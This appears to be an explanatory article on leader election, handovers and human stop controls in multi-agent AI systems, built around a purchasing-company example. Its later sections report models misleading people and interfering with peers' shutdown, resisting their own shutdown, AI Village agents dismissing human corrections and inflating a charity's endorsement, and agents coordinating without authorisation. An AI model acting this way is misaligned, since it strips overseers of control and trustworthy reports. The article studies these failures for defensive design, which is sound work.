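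Leases then prolonged the disruption. Another AWS system holds a lease on each physical server it manages. It needed DynamoDB to renew these leases, so they gradually expired during the outage. Programs already running on the servers were unaffected, but AWS could not start new ones on a server without a lease. When DynamoDB came back, so many servers needed new leases that attempts timed out before the system could complete them, which added more attempts to the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this situation. Engineers eventually limited the incoming work and restarted parts of the system, and all the servers had leases again about three hours after DynamoDB recovered.

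The purchasing group could have a similar problem if it kept all its leases in one database. An outage there would stop A from renewing its lease and B from getting one, even though both agents were working.

Later that morning, AWS's health checks tested new machines before their network settings had arrived, so the same machine could fail one check and pass the next. These false alarms triggered automatic failovers that took healthy capacity out of service. Engineers switched off the failovers at 9:36 and turned them back on at 14:09. AWS is now adding a limit on how much capacity one of these systems can remove when health checks fail. The purchasing company could likewise cap the number of automatic changes of lead agent per hour and call a person when the group reaches the cap.

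### When language models hold the election

Agents could also choose their lead through discussion, but experiments suggest this is less reliable than following a rule. *AGENTSNET* (Grötschla, Müller and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on five coordination problems, including leader election. In each test, 4, 8 or 16 agents formed a network and could message only their neighbours. After several rounds, each agent had to say whether it was the leader, and the group succeeded if exactly one said yes.

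| Model | Share of elections with exactly one leader |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 86% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 69% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 38% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 19% |

The researchers also tested Gemini 2.0 Flash in larger networks. With 100 agents, its success rate fell to nearly zero on all five problems.

A simple program could have solved all of these elections. Each agent had a unique name, so in each round it could have passed on the alphabetically first name it had heard so far. If the two most distant agents are D links apart, every agent knows the same name after D rounds, and the agents had 2D + 1 rounds. Across the five problems, groups often failed because the agents agreed on a strategy too late or followed different strategies without telling each other. They also tended to accept what their neighbours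 told them, even when it was wrong. In a real succession, one agent's mistaken claim that the others had chosen it might spread in the same way.

These models are old, and newer ones may do much better, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in Jones and colleagues' colour-choosing games. The task was also easier than a real succession because no agent crashed and there was no old lead to remove.

Agents may also form factions. *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues, 2026) reports elections among 9, 12 or 25 agents from up to five families of open models. In each round, every agent voted for a leader and sent its vote and a short message to two others. The group succeeded if one candidate got at least 75 per cent of the votes within 20 rounds. No agent had anything to gain from electing a leader from its own model family.

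Agents were more likely to adopt the votes of their own family when they could see which family each agent belonged to. The researchers grouped the agents by how often they followed each other's votes, then compared these groups with the families. On a scale where about 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match, the elections scored between 0.24 and 0.53 when families were visible and at most 0.08 when they were not.

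The labels caused this split, not similarities between the models. When the researchers gave agents false family names, the groups mostly followed the false names. Groups also formed around labels such as "teal" and "coral". The votes are the main evidence, but the messages are also consistent with campaigning along group lines, since agents mentioned model families only when they could see them.

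Visible families made elections take about 1.4 times as many rounds and 1.8 times as many tokens. The success rate fell by 4 per cent with nine agents, 14 per cent with twelve and 15 per cent with 25. In another test, groups elected a leader and submitted that leader's answers to difficult science questions. Groups with visible families answered correctly about 10 per cent less often than those without.

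The researchers tested only fairly small open models, and the 75 per cent threshold makes a divided vote more harmful than under simple majority rule. Still, the result matters for companies that use different models as backups to avoid shared errors. Del Giudice and colleagues suggest hiding the model names from the agents while keeping them available to the software that assigns work.

The best successor can depend on the situation. If A crashes during a contract negotiation, for example, C may be a better replacement than B because it knows more about contracts. The agents could usefully discuss who should take over in such cases, but the company can usually plan for them by writing a separate order of succession for each kind of work. With a written order, the result also doesn't depend on which agent argues most persuasively.

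### What current products offer

Claude Code's agent teams keep the same lead for the whole session, and they handle the loss of a teammate better than the loss of the lead. If an error in the connection to the model ends a teammate's turn, the lead automatically receives the error text, and the user can create a replacement. By default, however, all teammates run inside the lead's process, so they stop if it crashes. Anthropic warns that resuming the session does not bring these teammates back, and that the lead may try to message teammates that no longer exist. The task list survives on the user's computer, so the lead can hand the remaining tasks to new teammates.

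In *How to Run a Multi-Team Workflow in a Single Claude Code Session*, the developer Really Him disputes that the lead is fixed, reporting that the main session can tell the other agents to follow a different one, and that they do. This agent can then direct the work, ask the main session to create more agents, and later hand its role to another. But according to the post, only the main session has the tools to create teams and agents.

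The two accounts are compatible because they describe different kinds of authority. A teammate can gain the power to direct the others through instructions, which is useful if the main session's memory is filling up. But the main session keeps its special tools, and the team still depends on its process. The team can therefore change leads while the main session is working, but this does not protect the team if that session crashes.

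AWS's *Multi-agent orchestration*, a guide for companies that build agent systems, recommends documenting a fixed order of replacements for each critical agent, with a note of how much quality the group loses with each one. Health checks should trigger the change without waiting for a timeout. The software that coordinates the agents should have its own backups and keep its records in permanent storage, because it would lose records held only in memory if it failed. Agents should also be able to finish work already under way during a short outage.

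According to the guide, companies often set up replacements but never test them, so they discover the gaps during a real failure. It recommends deliberately causing faults on a regular schedule. The purchasing company could pause A for fifteen minutes during a quiet week while it holds an unsent approval for a £1 test payment, let the deputies elect B, and then wake A. If the payment goes through, the payment tool is not checking terms.

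## What must a successor agent inherit?

An election can make B the lead and give it authority over the payment tool, but B also has to know what A was doing. B needs a handover of A's knowledge, commitments and permissions.

### The contents of a handover

Suppose A stops halfway through the laptop order. Each part of the handover prevents a different mistake.

| Part of the handover | In the laptop order | What B may do without it |
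|---|---|---|
| Goal and its limits | 400 laptops that can run the design program, by 1 September, for at most £400,000 | Buy laptops without graphics cards |
| Plan | Test one laptop before paying for the other 399 | Pay for all 400 at once |
| Work in progress | The payer has sent a deposit of £31,000 | Send the deposit again |
| Promises to others | A told the supplier it would confirm by Friday | Miss the deadline and lose the price |
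| Reasons for decisions | A rejected the cheapest laptop because it overheats | Switch to the cheapest laptop to save money |
| Open doubts | Nobody has confirmed that the graphics card suits the program | Treat the choice of laptop as settled |
| Permissions | B may approve payments up to a set limit | Find that the payment tool refuses its approvals |

Agents are especially likely to lose limits on what they may do when they summarise. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found that summaries of real sessions between users and agents dropped instructions about how to work and what not to do six times more often than descriptions of what to build. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) gives an example in which a summary leaves out such a limit and the agent then deletes ten emails without approval. In its tests on programming sessions where users had set limits in their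 own words, summaries kept at most 28.6 per cent of those limits.

A handover can also mention a limit without making clear that it is binding. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang et al., 2026) describes how a condition that an agent must meet before acting turns into a caveat that the next agent may mention and set aside. For example, "Do not pay until someone has tested the graphics card" might become "graphics card not yet tested". In the paper's experiments, every such condition stayed intact when the researchers passed it on directly, but summarising it or merging it into a plan repeatedly weakened it. The purchasing company could therefore copy all limits word for word into a separate part of the handover, and have the payment tool enforce the most important ones.

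The handover should also separate facts from A's opinions. *Handoff Debt* (2026), a paper on interrupted programming tasks, includes a sample record that lists the files the previous agent changed and the result of its latest test. A separate part contains that agent's own notes on its understanding of the problem, its remaining uncertainty and its recommended next step. In the purchasing group, B can use the bank connection to confirm that the deposit went out, but only A's notes can explain why A chose the supplier. If the company removed A for misreading 400 as 4,000, those notes may repeat the error, so B should also receive the department's original request.

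### Every long task includes successions

Agents often hand over to themselves, because a language model can take in only a limited amount of text, called its context window. When an agent's history grows too long, a model usually writes a summary and the agent continues from that, which developers call compaction. According to *Slipstream* (2026), agents now compact routinely, well before the window is full. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out that whatever the summary leaves out no longer reaches the model in later steps.

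After compaction, the agent has the same name and permissions as before but knows only what the summary contains. *Beyond Compaction* (2026) explains that errors in a summary cannot be detected from the summary alone, so the agent may not notice them. A developer writing on slhck.info (2026) found built-in summaries too opaque for long tasks because he could not see which assumptions had survived, and he came to prefer explicit handovers. Before it has to replace A, the purchasing company could compare A's summaries with the original requests during ordinary work to learn what A's handovers tend to lose.

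Some developers instead start a fresh agent with an empty context window and a written handover. A talk by Anthropic staff, described by AI Engineer (2026), explains a version of this for large programming projects. The first agent uses the request to create a list of features, marked to show which ones pass their tests, along with a progress file, a code repository and a setup script. Later agents can use these files to see what is finished and what remains.

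Starting a fresh agent can also correct a model's behaviour. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work too early when it believed its context window was nearly full. Summarising did not fully solve this, but starting a fresh agent did. This added complexity, token use and delays, and it worked only if the handover gave the new agent enough to continue.

An agent's own notes may not contain enough for a successor. *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (Cognition, 2025) reports that the model, running in Cognition's programming agent Devin, wrote notes to itself without being asked. When Cognition relied on these notes instead of its own memory system, Devin performed worse. The model sometimes paraphrased the task and left out important details, and sometimes used more tokens on the notes than on the problem. Cognition thinks better instructions could improve the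 notes.

### How doubts disappear in the AI Village

The agents in the AI Village work from their own summaries for weeks. After every 40 actions, an agent decides what to add to its memory file, condensing the file if it has grown too long. The next session begins with the updated file. Kozobarich, who followed the project as an outside observer, found that conclusions survived this process while the uncertainty and reasoning behind them were often lost. Agents could often catch a mistake within a session by checking their action logs, but after several summaries they tended to accept the conclusion as settled.

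Repeated summarising can erase a doubt, even if each summary is careful. If each summary has a 90 per cent chance of keeping a doubt, the doubt has a 35 per cent chance of surviving ten summaries (0.9¹⁰). In the purchasing group, "the graphics card probably suits the program, but nobody has tested it" could become "the graphics card suits the program" long before A hands over to B.

A mistaken conclusion can also become more exaggerated over time. The Village agents built a tool for checking whether people qualify for benefits and offered it to charities. Heifer International sent a polite, probably automated rejection. The agents recorded this reply as evidence that the tool was useful and noted that all future messages should mention it. By the end of the campaign, they were telling people that Heifer's teams used the tool to check more than 100 million potential beneficiaries.

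Writing more did not solve the problem, because the agents rarely returned to what they had written. They wrote guides for newcomers but did not direct new agents to them, and they rediscovered lessons they had already recorded. They could search the Village's history, but this did not make it part of their working knowledge. Kozobarich's account shows that these failures happen, though not how often, because the Village is not a controlled experiment. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* offers some support from controlled tests, in which saving the full history to a file did not consistently work better than an ordinary summary.

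### TerraLingua

Kozobarich argues that records help only when successors reuse them, and cites *TerraLingua* (2026), a simulation of successive generations of agents. Each run started with 20 agents on a 50-by-50 grid. The agents had to find food, and each lived for at most 100 time steps. They could have offspring, send messages to agents nearby, and leave written notes that others could read, change or destroy. A run lasted up to 3,000 steps, so notes could outlive their authors by many generations.

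The researchers compared eight versions of this world, running each five times. In one version, agents could write notes but could not see existing ones. Groups in that version showed the least collective memory and division of labour. Their agents also rarely developed earlier ideas, whereas agents in the standard version wrote long series of notes, each drawing on previous ones. In one series, early proposals to cooperate grew into a formal plan for sharing energy.

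This result supports a narrower claim than Kozobarich's. The agents without useful records could not read them, while the Village agents could read theirs but often did not. Populations without readable notes also lasted longest, averaging 2,251 steps compared with 1,671 in the standard version. The researchers suggest that this was because these agents had less to process. The measures of collective memory and division of labour depend on how Claude models labelled the behaviour in the logs.

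Giving agents more history did not help either. When they saw their last 20 steps instead of only the latest one, populations lasted just 755 steps on average, and each agent wrote about half as many notes. The agents ran on a fairly small model, so a stronger model might have done better. For the purchasing company, the safest approach is to put a short handover in B's instructions and keep the longer records available for checking.

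### Testing what helps a successor

*Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (Li, Maeda and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of handing over the same unfinished work. GPT-5 began each of 739 tasks, and one of six models took over. The successor received the full history, the end of the transcript, or a structured record of the same length that listed facts, commitments, past actions and remaining work. In one kind of task, the first agent had already changed a customer's delivery address, and its successor had to handle further requests without repeating the change.

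| Model taking over | End of transcript | Structured record | Full history |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 44.7% | 52.1% | 57.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 41.1% | 50.2% | 52.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35.0% | 47.2% | 55.3% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 36.7% | 47.2% | 51.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 30.7% | 42.9% | 53.9% |
| Kimi K2 | 27.5% | 36.5% | 42.2% |

The percentages are the share of tasks in which the successor met every requirement. All six models did better with the structured record than with the end of the transcript, and the full history gave still better results. But even with the full history, the best model missed at least one requirement in 42 per cent of tasks.

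The advantage of the structured record may be somewhat smaller in practice. The tasks were artificial, and the researchers kept only those that depended on earlier history. In one of the three kinds of task, the model that wrote the structured record knew which items the successor would have to report. Kimi K2 met all of a task's requirements more often with the structured record, but the average share of requirements it met fell from 82.8 to 79.5 per cent.

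The best successor also depended on the job. In a separate test with the structured record, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite ranked second at finding the parts of a program relevant to a problem but fifth at continuing unfinished work. GPT-5.4 ranked fourth at finding the relevant parts and first at continuing the work. The purchasing company should therefore test B on half-finished orders, using the handover that B would receive.

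### Checkpoints and repeated actions

A checkpoint is a saved record from which another agent can resume. If A saves one every 20 steps and crashes at a random moment, B has to redo about ten steps. The record must be stored somewhere it will survive the crash. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes an early system that kept the agent's control program, its workspace and its record of events in one place, so a single failure could lose everything. Anthropic then moved the record elsewhere, so that if the control program crashes, a new one can fetch the record and continue from the last event.

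Even frequent checkpoints leave a gap between an action and its record. If A pays the deposit and crashes before recording it, B will think the deposit is still due. If A records the payment first and then crashes, B may wrongly think the supplier has been paid. To be safe, B has to be able to repeat the payment request without paying twice. Engineers call an action idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once.

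The company can achieve this by giving each payment its own identifier:

1. A records that it is about to pay a deposit of £31,000 for order 118, with the identifier "118-deposit".
2. A sends the payment request with that identifier. The bank connection pays the supplier and stores the identifier.
3. A crashes before recording the result.
4. B finds a payment without a result, so it sends the same request with the same identifier.
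5. The bank connection recognises the identifier, pays nothing and returns the original receipt.

The payment has to keep the same identifier across all attempts. If B created a new one for a retry, the company would pay twice. The fencing token would not prevent this because B is the current lead and its request carries the latest term.

Emails to suppliers usually have no such protection, so their wording matters. If B resends "add 400 laptops to our order", the supplier may send 800. Resending "the total for order 118 is 400 laptops" is much safer. If B can neither repeat an action safely nor find out whether it happened, it should ask a person.

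A successor can fail by stopping too early as well as by repeating work. *Do Not Restart* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has paid an invoice but not sent the receipt. Its successor must not pay again or report the job as finished. Before the successor proposes anything, the paper's system lists what is already settled and what remains to be done. The successor then submits a complete plan, and it can make changes only if the plan covers every remaining duty without undoing or repeating earlier work. The system accepts the job as finished only when real receipts confirm each step.

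Deng and colleagues tested this in five environments, with a cheaper model starting the work and a stronger one finishing it. With one pair of models, the system completed 70.8 per cent of tasks on average, at about 35 per cent of the cost of using the stronger model alone, which completed 69.6 per cent. The weak point is the list of remaining duties, because the later checks cannot recover a duty that the list omits. In an audit, it included 62 of 68 duties that required lasting changes.

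### Cold, warm and hot standbys

The company also has to decide how much of the handover B should receive before A fails. A cold standby starts only after the failure and then has to read everything. A warm standby has a recent copy of the state and needs to catch up on what has changed since. A hot standby follows the work continuously and can take over almost at once.

Suppose the handover record is 8,192 tokens long and A takes 300 steps a day. The table is based on a ten-minute timeout, followed by a preparation time of ten minutes for a cold standby or two minutes for a warm one.

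| Standby | When it reads the record | Tokens read per day | Idle time after a crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | Only after a crash | 0 | 20 minutes |
| Warm | Eight times a day | About 66,000 | 12 minutes |
| Hot | After every step | About 2.5 million | 10 minutes |

The hot standby reads more than 37 times as much as the warm one to save two minutes per crash. It would be more useful for a planned change of lead, where the group doesn't have to wait for a timeout.

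A hot standby uses far fewer tokens if it reads the record only when something has changed. Parakhin (2026), in *Token Coherence*, adapts this idea from computer processors, which mark old copies of data as invalid and fetch new ones when needed. If one step in ten changes A's record, B would read about 246,000 tokens a day instead of 2.5 million. At that rate of change, this approach used 92 per cent fewer tokens in Parakhin's simulations than sending every document to every agent at each step. The simulations did not test whether agents did their work well.

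Keeping B closely up to date can also pass A's mistakes on to it. If A misreads 400 laptops as 4,000, a hot standby copies the mistake within one step. A cold standby that starts from the department's request is more likely to notice it. The company could keep B as a warm standby but require it to reread the original request before it approves anything.

### When the successor is weaker

A deputy that makes more mistakes than the lead should not inherit all of its authority. Suppose the lead gets 5 per cent of orders wrong and may approve up to £50,000 alone. If a wrong order loses the whole amount, the expected loss on an order at the limit is

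0.05 × £50,000 = £2,500.

A deputy that gets 15 per cent wrong reaches the same expected loss of £2,500 at about £17,000 (£2,500 / 0.15), so its limit should be about a third of the lead's. This limit should apply to money the company could not recover, so the deputy could approve a larger order if the company can cancel it for free.

The company could use the following rule while a weaker deputy leads:

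- The deputy may approve an order alone if the company could lose at most £17,000 on it.
- Orders with a larger possible loss wait for a person in purchasing.
- Decisions that nobody can reverse, such as ending a supplier's contract, also wait for a person, whatever their value.
- The deputy may put any order on hold. If nobody answers before a deadline, the order stays on hold.

Under this rule, the £31,000 non-refundable deposit would wait for a person's approval, although the lead could have approved it. The payment tool should calculate the possible loss itself and keep a weekly total, so the deputy cannot avoid the limit by mislabelling an order or splitting it up. The company would sometimes lose a good price because nobody was available to approve the payment.

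During a long absence, these reviews could take up a lot of staff time. They would also show how often the deputy is right. If it does better than expected, the company could raise its limit.

Permissions are easier to adjust if agents don't hold the credentials. In Anthropic's managed system, passwords for outside services stay in a protected store, and a separate program uses them on the agent's behalf. The purchasing company could use such a program to give B a lower limit without giving it the bank password.

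### Replacing the lead with a newer model

A planned replacement gives the company time to prepare, but a better model may not behave like the old one under the same instructions. When Cognition moved Devin to Claude Sonnet 4.5, it rebuilt the agent because the new model broke its assumptions about how to design one. The model sometimes underestimated how much of its context window was left and took shortcuts. Cognition had to add reminders at the beginning and end of its instructions to counter this. The model behaved normally when Cognition gave it a window of a million tokens but limited its use to 200,000. The rebuilt Devin was twice as fast and did 12 per cent better on the company's own tests.

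Such adjustments can quickly become unnecessary. Anthropic added fresh starts to its own system because Sonnet 4.5 had the same habit, but found that Opus 4.5 no longer needed them. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) explains that the software around a model contains assumptions about what the model cannot do, which go out of date as models improve. When Anthropic tried to simplify one of its systems all at once, it could not match the original performance or tell which parts mattered, so it then removed one part at a time and checked the effect.

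Good benchmark results are not enough to justify a switch. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, a promotional page about Cognition, reports that Cognition's engineers have seen models do very well on a benchmark and then fail as soon as the engineers tried to use them. The purchasing company should test the new model on its own work. It could first give the model old orders, including some half-finished ones, with the payment tool disconnected. The new model could then propose decisions on live orders while the old one still makes them, and later take the lead on small purchases.

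A person should judge the cases where the two models disagree, because the old lead may have been wrong. Finding rare problems takes many cases. If the new model ignores a spending limit on 1 per cent of orders, the company must rehearse about 300 orders to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing this at least once (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). It may find such problems sooner if it also writes test orders designed to make the model break particular limits.

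When the company switches leads, it can avoid some handovers by letting the old lead finish its open orders while the new one takes all new requests. Cognition kept the old Devin available for users who preferred it. The purchasing company could likewise keep the old model on standby until its developer withdraws it, and return to it if the new lead fails in a way the rehearsal missed.

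## Can people still stop a group built to survive the loss of any member?

People can stop such a group if the company plans how to stop it as carefully as it plans succession. The succession process repairs the loss of any agent as if it were a fault, so it also undoes a manager's decision to remove one.

### How a deputy completes a purchase that a manager stopped

Suppose A, the purchasing lead, has agreed to buy 200 monitors for £40,000 and is about to pay a non-refundable deposit of £12,000. A manager learns that the police are investigating the supplier for fraud, and switches A off.

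| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:00 | The manager switches A off, and its heartbeats stop. |
| 14:05 | The manager checks that A is still off and goes to a meeting. |
| 14:10 | B's timeout runs out. C, D and E vote for B, which becomes lead for term 2. |
| 14:11 | B registers term 2 with the payment tool. |
| 14:12 | B reads in the handover that the deposit is due by 17:00. |
| 14:14 | B approves the deposit, and the payer sends it. |

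No agent disobeyed the manager, and every mechanism worked as the company intended. The deposit was below the £17,000 that a weaker deputy may risk alone, so B did not have to ask anyone. The payment tool would have refused a late approval from A, but it accepted B's because B held the latest term. The good handover made things worse, because a deputy that knew nothing about the deposit would not have paid it.

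### Telling a removal from a failure

A missing heartbeat looks the same whether the lead agent crashed or a person stopped it, so the person has to record the reason. The record also has to show what should happen next, because switching off the lead can mean several things.

| What the manager wants | Who leads | What happens to open orders |
|---|---|---|
| Hold one order | A | That order waits and the others continue |
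| Replace a faulty lead | B, immediately | B checks them against the original requests and continues |
| Remove the lead until someone has investigated | Nobody, until a person names a successor | They all wait |
| Stop the whole group | Nobody | They all wait, and the workers stop too |

The manager in the example wanted to hold one order but could only switch off the agent. If a person stops the lead without choosing an option, the group should wait for a person to name a successor. The company can let B start later, but it can't get the deposit back. Marking the lead ineligible, as DynamoDB does before an update, would not be enough because doing so immediately starts an election.

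The payment tool should enforce the stop, because a deputy might miss or misread a message from the manager. The tool should check for a stop before every payment and refuse to register a new lead while a stop is in force. Otherwise B could win an election for a later term, and the tool would accept its approvals. The stop control should also record the stop before it switches A off. If it switched A off first and then failed before recording the stop, A's silence would look like a crash.

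Only people should be able to lift a stop, change the order of succession or give an agent access to payments. If an agent could appoint its own deputies, it might create one that the stop does not cover. CrowdStrike, an American security company, sells a tool that it claims shuts down an agent, prevents it from restarting and cuts off its network access, according to Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it's now able to shut down rogue AI agents*.

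In Claude Code's agent teams, if Claude messages a teammate that is no longer running, the software automatically restarts that teammate within the same session and restores any saved conversation. This is useful after a crash, but Anthropic does not say whether a message also restarts a teammate that the user stopped on purpose.

Stopping the agents does not undo actions they have already started. Gulf News' *AI's kill switch* gives the example of an agent that has sent a payment instruction to another system, which may carry it out after the agent has stopped. The business then has to find out whether the payment is pending, complete or still possible to stop. The article also reports August 2026 guidance from the National Cyber Security Centre, the British government's cybersecurity agency. It advises that emergency controls may have to restrict network access and cut the links between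 agents and the computers that run their models, because ending the agents' own processes may not be enough.

### Authority that people must renew

People will stop the group only if someone notices that something is wrong. The company can cover the times when nobody is watching by putting all of the group's authority on a lease that expires unless a person renews it.

A shorter lease limits how long the group can run unsupervised, but it also causes more accidental stops. Suppose staff forget one renewal in 200:

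| Renewal | Longest time without a person's approval | Accidental stops |
|---|---|---|
| Every 8 hours | 8 hours | 5 or 6 a year |
| Every day | 24 hours | About 2 a year |
| Every week | 7 days | About 1 every 4 years |

The lease has to cover the deputies and workers as well. If only A's authority lapsed, the deputies would treat this as a failure and elect B. Similarly, the NCSC recommends that each agent have its own identity and limited credentials that soon expire, according to SC Magazine UK.

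A person also has to renew the lease. If an employee writes a script that renews it every morning, the group can run for months after everyone has stopped paying attention. Even without a script, people may renew out of habit. The company could show them a short list of the previous day's largest payments and ask them to confirm it, though some will confirm without reading.

### Testing a halt of the whole group

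Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposes a "stand-down drill", in which an organisation tells its agents to stop, then checks that they have lost access to its systems and stopped all activity. It argues that organisations should run the drill before giving agents any access, and should test the agents while they are working as a team.

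A drill that stops one agent at a time would miss the problem in the monitor order, because A did stop. Stopping the recognised lead may also leave other coordination in place. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concerns an incident at OpenAI in which about 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated from one another coordinated without an authorised lead.

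The drill has to last longer than the slowest step in the succession. The last deputy stands for election after 13 minutes, and a cold standby may then need another ten minutes to prepare. If the manager checked after five minutes, the group would look as if it had stopped. The manager should wait at least half an hour, and also check after any job that the agents have scheduled for the night. During the wait, staff could attempt a £1 payment with each agent's credentials and confirm that the tool refuses every payment.

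This drill has the opposite aim of the failover test, in which the company pauses A and expects B to take over. A group could pass either test and fail the other, so the company needs both, and it should repeat this drill whenever it adds an agent or a tool.

### When the stop control itself fails

One objection is that the stop control becomes a new single point of failure. If the payment tool has to check a record of stops before it pays, an outage of that record affects every order. An attacker who could block the record might also halt purchasing.

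The usual reply is that when the control fails, it should default to stopping. Hemingway (2026), in *Four experiments in AI agent kill switches*, calls this failing closed and recommends it along with controls that cover all of an organisation's agents. Suppose the payment tool cannot reach the record for one hour a month. If it makes no payments during those outages, payments are held up for about 12 hours a year. If it keeps paying, a manager's stop has no effect during those hours, and an attacker could try to cause more outages. For a company that buys laptops and monitors, a late payment is usually the smaller problem.

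Failing towards stopping does not help if the control receives the manager's command but does not act on it. A second route can help, such as having a person in finance telephone the bank to freeze the account. If each route fails once in every 100 times it is needed, and the two fail independently, both will fail once in every 10,000. Either route should be enough to stop payments, so the company will have accidental stops from both. The company could require two people to lift a stop, to prevent one person from restarting the group too soon.

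Stopping a group of agents is not always safe. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* warns that shutting down a model could disrupt critical services that rely on it. If the agents order oxygen for a hospital, deliveries should continue even if the stop control fails. The hospital could have an ordinary program repeat the standing orders while staff take over the rest. It could then stop the agents without interrupting the oxygen supply, but it would have to keep enough staff who know how to do the work.

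Even the purchasing company has some orders it should not simply abandon. If the payer has sent a deposit and the rest is due tomorrow, stopping for several days could cost the company both the deposit and the goods. The stop should therefore produce a list of open orders with their deadlines, and a person should decide which to complete and which to cancel.

IT Brew asks whether the vendor or the customer's head of IT has the right to shut down AI inside business software. US Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to halt them.

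If A and B run on models from different developers, neither developer could stop the purchasing group by halting its own model. The group would treat the loss of A's model as a failure and carry on under B. Using different developers' models protects the company against an outage, but it also makes it more important for the company to have its own way to stop the group. The company should also decide in advance whether B may take over when a developer has withdrawn A's model for safety reasons, since B would inherit the orders A had already approved.

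### Requests that agents can refuse

A person who cannot reach the stop control may ask one agent to stop the others. In Claude Code's agent teams, the lead can ask a teammate to shut down, but the teammate can reject the request with an explanation. A teammate that agrees still finishes its current request or tool call first. If a teammate runs inside the lead's process, the user can select it and stop it directly.

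It makes sense to let agents refuse each other's shutdown requests. If a checker had to obey a faulty purchasing lead, the lead could shut it down just as the checker was about to reject a bad contract. Refusing may also protect half-finished work. But these reasons apply to requests between agents. If the company wants a human manager's stop order to be final, the manager should not have to send it through the lead, because the other agents could then refuse it like any other request from an agent.

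Agents can also disagree with people about what happened. According to Kozobarich, the agents in the AI Village once spent a day looking for a document that did not exist. When people told them so, the agents took the correction as an attempt to make them doubt themselves. Their logs were evidence that they had searched for the document, but not that it had ever existed. A history of the Village written by one of the agents later presented the episode as a moment when they chose their shared experience over what the authorities told them.

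In another case, the agents were playing a game in which some of them were secret saboteurs. They voted out an agent called Claude Code after it had a technical failure. The next day an administrator explained that the failure had been real. The agents acknowledged this but let their vote stand, and one of them recorded in its memory that Claude Code had made a false claim about technical problems.

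Kozobarich reports that the agents usually accept correction without trouble, and the vote took place in a game, where little depended on it. The danger for the purchasing company is that its agents might treat a manager's explanation as one more piece of evidence. If the manager tells B that the monitor supplier may be fraudulent, B might find a note that the supplier passed its checks and conclude that the manager is mistaken. Staff can stop B through its permissions without having to persuade it. They should also write the reason for A's removal into the handover themselves, so that B does not record the removal as a crash.

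### Agents that protect other agents

Some models have interfered with another model's shutdown without being told to protect it. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Each learned only that another model existed and how that model had behaved towards it. All eight sometimes acted to keep the other model running, for example by giving misleading information or interfering with the shutdown. The highest reported rate was 99 per cent, which was not typical. Models protected cooperative peers more often, but also protected some they recognised as uncooperative. They resisted their own shutdown more when a peer was present.

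The researchers do not claim to know why, but Fortune (2026) quotes them suggesting a general aversion to harming other agents, or something that resembles solidarity among AI systems. In Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026), John Dickerson of Mozilla.ai finds the result unsurprising, since models learn from human text and people tend to protect each other. Peter Wallich, a researcher at the Constellation Institute, thinks the study treats the models too much like people and that the models are "just doing weird things". Yujin Potter, one of the study's researchers, replied that "peer-preservation" describes an outcome and does not imply a motive.

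Other critics object that the models may have recognised the situation as a test, in which case their behaviour may be a poor guide to ordinary use. This objection is more serious for a company that wants to know how often to expect such behaviour, since most examples of scheming by AI systems come from laboratories, as Axios notes. The argument about motives matters less here, because a deputy that hides the lead's mistakes does the same harm whatever the cause.

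Dawn Song, who led the study, is most concerned about systems in which one AI monitors another. She argues that oversight breaks down if the monitor protects its peer. The purchasing company can reduce this risk without knowing how common this behaviour is. It can have a person or an ordinary program compare orders with requests and decide whether to remove A, and it can deny the deputies access to the stop control. B could still review A's orders, but the company should not treat a good report from B as enough to prove that A is working well.

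### Is a group with divided authority easier to control?

Supporters of divided authority argue that it limits the damage one faulty or misaligned agent can do. Gulf News reports that the NCSC recommends giving each agent access only to what its task requires, which can help keep one failure from spreading to other systems. In IT Brew, Brian Trzupek of the digital security company DigiCert similarly advises companies to list all their agents, divide them into small groups, and give each agent's work an identity whose access they can revoke.

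Critics think dividing authority creates its own problems. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns in international guidance on AI agents that dependencies between parts of a system and gaps in accountability can interact unpredictably (quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals). As organisations give agents more authority, the combined risks become harder to predict, observe and contain.

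Agents may also strengthen each other's mistakes. Kozobarich found that when several Village agents reached the same interpretation, they began to treat their agreement as evidence. She also describes an experiment on the "Mandela effect", in which many people share a false memory. Researchers placed one group of agents in discussions where other agents gave persuasive but false evidence about checkable facts. The first group later adopted the false claims as memories.

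How much protection remains depends on how often the agents fail together. Suppose one agent that can both approve and send payments has a 1 per cent chance of making a harmful payment in a given month. If the company divides these powers between two agents that fail independently, the chance that both go wrong in that month is 0.01 per cent. If a fifth of their failures have a common cause, including cases where one agent talks the other into a mistake, the beta-factor model gives

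0.2 × 0.01 + (0.8 × 0.01)² ≈ 0.21 per cent.

The division then makes a harmful payment about five times less likely, instead of 100 times.

The division can also make it harder to find the cause when something goes wrong. Ariel Parnes of Mitiga, a security company, told Cybernews that the difficult part is knowing in time which agent to stop and proving afterwards what it did. If the payer sends money to the wrong bank account, the finder may have copied the account number wrongly, the checker may have missed the error, or the lead may have changed the number. Where stopping is safe, the manager can halt the whole group before looking for the cause.

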